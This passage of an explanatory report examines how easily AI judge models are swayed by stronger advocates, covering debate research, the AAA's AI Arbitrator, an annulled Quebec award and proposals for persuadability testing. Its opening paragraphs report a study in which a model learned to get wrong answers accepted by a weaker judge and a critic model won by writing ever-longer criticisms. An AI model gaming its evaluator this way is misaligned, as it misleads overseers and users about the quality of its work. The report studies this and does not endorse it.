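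The risk may grow when a model is trained on its judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker judge model accepted its answer. Without an opponent, it learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Training it against a critic largely prevented this and raised its peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

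But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. When the researchers set no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes.

### What happens when one advocate is better

Khan and colleagues measured accuracy with copies of the same model arguing both sides, whereas Suttle and Lillis deliberately used unequal advocates. The effect of this difference can be estimated with the rating system that Khan and colleagues borrowed from chess, in which each advantage multiplies a debater's odds of winning.

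Suppose the right answer wins 76% of debates between equal advocates, as it did with the AI judges in the story experiment, so its odds are about 3.2 to 1. Suppose also that one advocate is good enough to win 76% of the time on an evenly balanced question, which was the average for the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair in the legal trials. That advocate multiplies its own side's odds by about 3.2 and divides the other side's odds by the same amount.

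The table shows how often the judge would choose the right answer. In the last column, the judge cannot tell which answer is right, so being right gives no advantage.

| Who argues for the right answer | Right answer is easier to defend | Neither answer is easier to defend |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal advocates | 76% | 50% |
| The better advocate | 91% | 76% |
| The worse advocate | 50% | 24% |
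| Better and worse equally often | 70% | 50% |

If the right answer is easier to defend, unequal advocates reduce accuracy from 76% to 70%. They would do no harm overall if the better advocate were on the right side about 64% of the time, which could happen if good lawyers turned down weak cases. The story experiment fits this picture. Human judges there most often made mistakes because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

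If neither answer is easier to defend, the inequality changes who wins but not the average accuracy. The more a hard legal case resembles the last column, the more the objection to a persuadable judge is about fairness rather than accuracy.

### Why the debate results may not apply to hard cases

In the debate experiments, the right answer usually had an advantage because the judge could check something, such as whether a quotation was in the story or whether a program worked on a particular input. Some parts of a legal argument can also be checked, such as whether a precedent exists and what the court decided in it, though the legal judge models couldn't look this up. Other parts can't be checked this way. In the Colorado case, the judges disagreed about whether the state's restriction on criminal records went too far, and no quotation could have proved either side wrong.

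One decision in a hard case can still be better than another, for example because an advocate raised a legal point that the judge would have missed. Suttle and Lillis propose studying the written decisions more closely to find out when hearing arguments improves them.

Researchers could also use legal problems that have a correct answer. GPT-5 always solved the problem about which state's law applied to a car accident. Researchers could have GPT-5.1 argue for the wrong state's law and GPT-4o for the right one, then test whether a judge model still answers correctly. If its accuracy fell, persuasion would be causing legal errors as well as settling questions that the law leaves open.

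### Who benefits from a persuadable judge

Suttle argues that a judge who tends to agree with the stronger advocate, whatever the merits, is unfair because this gives an advantage to anyone who can pay for the best advocate, "whether human or AI". In Suttle's view, this at best reproduces an inequality the justice system already has. It would worsen that inequality if AI judges turned out to be easier to persuade than human ones.

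The legal trials support the first step of this argument, since every judge model favoured some advocates over others. They didn't test whether paying more gets a favoured advocate. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-4o, but either can write a 300-word argument very cheaply.

Cheap AI advocates might therefore narrow the gap between rich and poor parties. Someone without a lawyer could at least submit a competent argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI can out-persuade skilled people gives some reason for optimism. But the advocates in the legal trials started with a clear summary of the facts and the legal question. A person without a lawyer would have to work out which facts matter and notice if the model had invented a precedent. A weaker model would also put its user at a disadvantage.

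The advantage might disappear if both parties used the same model. The legal trials partly support this, because most judges had little preference between the most evenly matched advocates. A court could offer both parties the same advocate model.

However, the same model doesn't always argue equally well. GPT-4o did better after reading a summary of the real arguments, and a richer party could pay for such research. It could also generate many arguments and submit the best one. In the 2024 debates, Kenton and colleagues found signs that choosing the best of four arguments made a debater more persuasive but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. If legal cases work the same way, the extra spending would help a party win without leading to better decisions. If the court used an open-weight model as its judge, a company with many cases before it could even use a copy to train its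 advocate.

Another reply is that human courts already reward good lawyers, as the large difference between types of lawyer in Philadelphia murder cases shows. A court therefore can't reject AI judges merely because advocates influence them, but the existing inequality doesn't justify accepting a larger one.

AI judges could also make the inequality more uniform. A style of argument that persuades one human judge may fail on another. But if a court system used one model for thousands of cases, a party that discovered what persuades it could use the same approach every time.

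### How persuadable a judge should be

Suttle and Lillis do not think there is a correct amount of persuadability. They report that the better advocate sometimes has a very strong effect even on the larger models. Whether that effect is excessive, they write, is "ultimately a political question". The answer depends on what people expect of their justice system, especially how it should treat people less able to argue their case.

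Suttle's comments to Legal Futures were stronger than the paper. Suttle said that "an overly persuadable judge is a bad judge", which is compatible with the paper because "overly" already means too much. But Suttle also called it "undesirable" that the advocate's quality should affect the outcome "to this extent". That is a judgment about the measured effect, which the paper treats as a political question. Suttle is entitled to make that judgment, but the experiment doesn't prove it correct.

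How easily a judge should be persuaded depends partly on how reliable its own first view is. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to start with a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 4% of the time before the debates and 20% afterwards, so it would have benefited from being easier to persuade. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 17% to 6%, even though it had heard the case for the right answer.

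A single limit on persuadability would therefore be hard to justify by accuracy. A limit based on fairness is easier to define. For example, a legislature could decide how much a party's chance of winning may depend on its advocate, then test judge models with the most unevenly matched advocates it expects in real cases.

### Judging AI judges by their opinions

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed a different standard in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that we should in principle accept an AI judge if its written opinions regularly beat human judges' opinions in contests of persuasiveness and it is secure against hacking. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the opinions come from anything like human judgment.

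The proposal is practical for hard cases because evaluators can compare two opinions without knowing the right answer. But it measures only how persuasive a judge's opinions are, so it doesn't show how easily the judge is persuaded. A model could write excellent opinions and still decide for whichever party had the better advocate.

*Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI* (Sarra, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from persuasiveness, which suggests a further objection. Persuasion is a psychological effect that a speaker can achieve by any means, including ones unrelated to reason. Persuasiveness is a quality of an argument that can withstand rational opposition, though such an argument may fail to convince a prejudiced listener. A competition measures the effect on its evaluators, while the case for accepting an AI judge depends on the quality of the judge's reasoning. Expert evaluators would reduce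 this problem but might not solve it, because the two law graduates in the Maynooth and UCD study agreed only slightly more often than chance.

Even perfect evaluators could miss unstable decisions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model can give opposite answers to the same problem without unsound analysis in either. Both answers might do well in a competition where evaluators read only one opinion per case. A stricter version of Volokh's test would have the AI judge decide each case several times, with different advocates on each side, and count how often the same party won.

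## What the finding means where AI already helps decide cases

The judge models in the experiment read an argument from each side and named a winner. Few of the AI tools that courts use or plan to use do this. The result matters most for tools that propose a winner and hardly applies to tools that never weigh the parties' arguments.

### Research, sorting and drafting in the courts

In June 2026 the British government announced that it would develop AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. Legal Futures described them as assistants for judges. The government's announcement, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (2026), says they would help "legal professionals" with routine casework, including research and case analysis. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) lists judges,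 lawyers and court staff as users. Who uses them matters because a tool that helps a barrister prepare a case does the job of an advocate model, while one that analyses the case for the judge comes closer to being a judge model.

The government announced the assistants before they existed, and plans to try them in "highly controlled environments" before any court uses them. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, told New Law Journal that the pilot must be "thoroughly evaluated". The trial would be a good opportunity to measure how easily the assistants are persuaded. In the Crown Court, juries decide guilt, but judges decide sentences and points of law, such as whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence. Testers could give an assistant the same application with a strong defence argument and then a weak one, and compare its analyses.

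The study's result does not apply to two other tools the government announced, because neither has to choose between two arguments. One helps judges find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. The other, which is being tested in the immigration and asylum tribunals, transcribes judges' case notes. Either tool could still make mistakes.

In the German pilots, IBM is working with regional courts on a wider range of systems, from case management to drafting judgments, according to Suttle. A skilled advocate has little chance to sway a drafting tool if the judge picks the winner before the tool writes up the reasons. But if the tool writes a full draft first, it has to pick a winner itself, as the judge models did.

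Suttle also cites research from Northwestern University suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work. That figure does not measure how many are exposed to the problem, because it includes judges who use AI to look up a statute as well as those who ask it which side is right.

A tool that never names a winner could still favour the better advocate. When asked for a neutral summary, it might describe the better-written argument more fully or list more objections to the other one. Suttle and Lillis did not test this, since they recorded only which party the model chose.

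### How the AI Arbitrator handles the parties' arguments

The closest match to the experiment is in arbitration, where the parties to a dispute agree to have a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, settle it. The decision, called an award, is usually binding. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It has since opened the service to other commercial disputes.

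Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. The rules and the service's current web page, American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, set out these steps:

1. The claimant files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The other party, the respondent, has ten business days to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply.
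2. The AI summarises each party's submissions, and the parties check or correct the summaries.
3. The AI summarises the whole case, including each side's position and the key issues. The parties can comment on this for the human arbitrator.
4. The AI analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

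The AI therefore reads competing arguments and proposes a winner, much as the judge models did. The summaries might make the AI harder to sway, because rewriting both sides' submissions in one style could remove some of the advantage of better prose. But each party can correct its summary, and a party with a good lawyer will probably do this better than a party without one.

The claimant always files first and can also file a reply, which is the final submission unless the respondent has a counterclaim. If the AI reads the submissions in that order, any position bias would consistently favour either claimants or respondents. Running each case in both orders would reveal such a bias.

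A respondent who files nothing takes a bigger risk, because the case goes ahead and the AI has only the other side's argument. In the one-sided trials, such an argument usually failed to persuade the large closed models but persuaded most of the others. The human arbitrator can't easily make up for the missing side, because the rules limit both the AI and the human to the positions, arguments and evidence in the submissions.

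The study's percentages may not apply to this system. The AAA trained it on real construction awards and had experts refine it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025). It also works from full submissions with evidence, not a one-page summary, and many construction disputes depend on what happened rather than on a difficult point of law. These differences could make it more or less persuadable than the models Suttle and Lillis tested.

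A related product could give well-prepared parties a further advantage. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party to a construction dispute submit its case and receive a simulated decision. The simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. The association stresses in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) that the two are separate tools and that the simulator is for planning and settlement. Even so, a party that can run it repeatedly could try several versions of an argument and file the one that did best. Repeated runs would also make the simulator convenient for measuring persuadability.

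There may not be many real awards to study yet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026. The AAA advertises 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%, but it published nearly the same figures in October 2025 as results from "early testing", before the service opened.

### The award that a Quebec court annulled

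A court in Quebec has already had to decide how much of an arbitrator's work AI may do. An association of residential care providers and one of its members claimed about C$1.2 million from the province's public health authority. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline. The court decisions, earlier award and scholarly article he cited did not exist. In April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

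Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had improperly delegated the decision, but Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If he is right, the AI was used only after the decision, so advocates could not have changed the outcome by persuading it. If the AI supplied the reasoning, as the court found, its persuadability could have mattered, but nobody needed to investigate that to settle the case.

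The ruling starts from the same principle as the study, *audi alteram partem*. Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, quotes the court's maxim that "he who decides must hear", meaning that a party has been heard only if the person who decides the case listened to them. This raises a question about any system that drafts decisions, because an arbitrator who reads only the AI's analysis has not really heard the parties, even if the arbitrator signs the award. But the AAA's parties agree to an AI preliminary decision, whereas the Quebec parties had chosen a person and expected that person to decide.

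The court compared acceptable uses of AI to the work of a law clerk and accepted that an award may survive minor or peripheral use. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the case, suggests that this award might have survived if Jeanniot had verified the sources.

Invented citations are also fairly easy to prove. The court did not need an expert to find that Jeanniot had used AI, because anyone could look for the cases and fail to find them. An award that favours the better advocate leaves no such evidence. All its precedents may be real and its reasoning sound, and the losing party would have to run the case again to learn whether a better lawyer would have won.

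### What the rules require

The Irish Judicial Council's guidelines caution judges against relying on AI for legal analysis, according to Suttle. A judge who follows this advice is at less risk from a persuadable model, but the advice doesn't include any way to find out how persuadable a particular tool is.

The president of the Irish High Court, David Barniville, issued a practice direction in August 2026 that took effect the following month. Under it, lawyers and litigants could face sanctions, including costs, if their use of AI leads to fake citations (The Irish Times, *Lawyers could face sanctions including costs if AI leads to fake citations*, 2026). This could help indirectly, since a judge or a model that reads fewer invented precedents has fewer false reasons to side with anyone, but it doesn't address cases where a party wins by making better use of real precedents.

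The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more relevant, because it regulates the tools themselves. It classes AI tools as high-risk if they help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and it treats similar tools in arbitration the same way. The duties for these systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

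The Act does not mention persuadability. It requires suitable levels of accuracy and robustness, but a developer could test accuracy on questions with known answers without learning how the system behaves in hard cases. The requirement to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, which include the right to a fair hearing, is more promising. After this study, a developer would find it difficult to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. A regulator could therefore ask for a persuadability test without a new law, but a developer might reasonably reply that the Act doesn't specify one.

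### What a persuadability test would involve

Legal Futures reported that Suttle and Lillis did not call for a ban on legal AI, but said that anyone evaluating a tool for legal decisions should measure and disclose its persuadability. In the expanded manuscript, they ask for slightly less, writing that decisions to deploy such tools must take account of how persuadable and stable the specific models are. That would require a court to know the results, but not to tell the parties.

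Parties have good reason to want them too, because someone deciding whether to accept an AI-led arbitration would benefit from knowing how much the result is likely to depend on their lawyer.

The published prompts and code are a useful starting point, but a real system needs a test that matches its own work. For the AI Arbitrator, it might have these parts:

- **Cases.** Sixty past disputes of the kind the system handles, both hard and routine.
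- **Submissions.** A strong and a weak submission for each side of each case, using the same evidence.
- **Main trials.** Every case with the stronger advocate on each side, in both orders, three times each. That makes 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 runs.
- **One-sided trials.** Some cases in which one party files nothing.
- **Useful persuasion.** Some cases in which one party supplies a genuine, decisive precedent that the file otherwise lacks. A good system should change its answer here.

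Each advocate argues both sides equally often, so an uneven draw can't affect the score. If the stronger advocate's true win rate varies between cases by the 15 points assumed earlier, the measured average would usually be within about five points of the true average.

The table gives a rough estimate of what the main trials would cost. It assumes $3 per million tokens the system reads and $15 per million it writes.

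| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the system on short summaries | 1,500 tokens read and 5,000 written per run | About $60 |
| Running it on full case files | 200,000 tokens read and 20,000 written per run | About $650 |
| Submissions by models | 240 submissions, 3,000 tokens written for each | About $11 |
| Submissions by lawyers | 240 submissions, four hours each at $200 an hour | $192,000 |

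Computing costs are therefore not a serious obstacle, even if these guesses are too low by a factor of ten. Lawyers' time is by far the largest expense. The AAA charges $2,500 per claim, or about $192,000 to file 77 claims. A cheaper version could use models for most of the submissions and lawyers for a few cases, to check that the system responds to human advocacy the same way.

The test would also have to be repeated whenever the model changes. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, who all work with the dispute-resolution company Kleros, describe an experiment on this in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They gave models 99 real disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, decided 11 cases differently from Opus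 4.7, ten of them in the exchange's favour.

The researchers did not report running the same version twice, so ordinary inconsistency may explain some of the 11 changes. But it poorly explains why they split ten to one in direction, since random changes would split that unevenly or more so only about 1% of the time. The experiment measured which side the models favoured, not how persuadable they were, but an update that changes one could easily change the other.

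Ast, George and Dean want the parties to know which model and version decides their case, and they suggest using panels of several models. Kleros sells decisions by panels of human jurors, so it has a commercial interest in the idea of panels. The argument for naming the version doesn't depend on that interest, because a persuadability score is of little use to parties who don't know whether it applies to the current model.

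### What a published score would miss

A test with prepared submissions would not cover everything a good lawyer does, such as finding a missing document or noticing that a claim is out of time. It also would not cover arguments that a party had refined against the system itself, with a tool like the Resolution Simulator. A well-resourced party's real advantage could therefore be larger than the test measures.

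Publishing a single number would also encourage developers to lower it, which they could do by making the system ignore both sides. The trials with a decisive precedent would guard against this if developers had to publish both results. Until someone tests human arbitrators in the same way, a party couldn't tell from the score whether it would be better off with a human one.

The wording of the disclosure also matters. Researchers at UCD and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that they had lost a court case decided with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked or how it had reached its recommendation. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, both kinds of explanation increased trust. On a seven-point scale, people's intention to appeal fell from 5.26 with no explanation to 4.46 with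 one kind and 4.33 with the other.

The press release presents this as good news for courts, but an explanation can reassure people without improving the decision. A general account of how a system works might discourage a party from appealing a result that depended on the other side's lawyer. It would be more useful to tell parties, for example, that swapping the two advocates in tests changed a party's chance of winning by 25 percentage points.

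### What a human reviewer can catch

The AAA answers most concerns about its system by pointing to the human arbitrator, who is responsible for finding and correcting any errors. It says on its website that only the human decides the case. Its chief technology officer, whom Suttle quotes, placed more emphasis on the AI, saying that the concept is "to let the AI lead" while the human reviews and validates its output.

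Reviewers can readily catch some errors by looking up a precedent or checking a date. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a judge model's final answer occasionally contradicted its own reasoning, which an attentive reader would also spot. It is much harder to tell when advocates have swayed the AI, because in a hard case a well-reasoned draft for either side can look correct. The reviewer would have to work out whether the AI would have decided differently with other advocates, which can't be determined from the draft.

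How much a review helps depends on how often the arbitrator departs from the draft. An experiment could measure this by giving arbitrators the same files, half with a draft for the claimant and half with a draft for the respondent. Suppose the claimant won 75% of the time with the first draft and 25% with the second. The draft would then have changed the claimant's chance by 50 points. If exchanging the advocates changed the chance of a favourable draft by 25 points, the effect on the final award through the draft would be:

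0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, or 12.5 points

In this example, the review halves the effect of the AI's persuadability, although the advocates may also sway the arbitrator directly. Detecting a 20-point influence from the draft would require about 190 decisions under the formula used earlier for human judges, or about 380 hours at two hours each.

Courts and arbitration bodies could collect simpler evidence from real cases by recording how often human reviewers overturn the AI's draft decisions. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether human review had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. A low rate of overturned drafts would be hard to interpret, though, because it could mean that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators hardly questioned them.

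Suttle's main worry about human review is that people won't have enough time for it. A model doing "research and case analysis" may not make decisions, Suttle told Legal Futures, but it still shapes the ones people make, and there is a tension when those people are under heavy pressure. The Crown Court had a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly. A judge with too many cases has a strong incentive to accept a plausible analysis without rereading the arguments.

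Irish Legal News' *New research explores judicial attitudes to AI* describes focus groups with 12 senior judges, including five members of the UK Supreme Court. One raised a similar concern about judges becoming "de-skilled and pressing buttons". Another thought a "cheap and cheerful AI tool" could handle small civil claims. Many people bring such claims without a lawyer, so the gap in skill between the two sides could be wide.

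Time pressure may affect arbitration too. The AAA expects its system to speed up cases and increase their number, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. An arbitrator who worked through all the submissions independently would lose much of the time the AI is supposed to save.

As a compromise, arbitrators could take a random sample of cases, perhaps one in ten, and write down a provisional decision from the original submissions before seeing any of the AI's analysis. Comparing those decisions with the AI's drafts would show how often the two disagree, and comparing them with the signed awards would show how often arbitrators change their minds after reading a draft. If they nearly always moved towards the draft, the AI would in practice be deciding many of the close cases.
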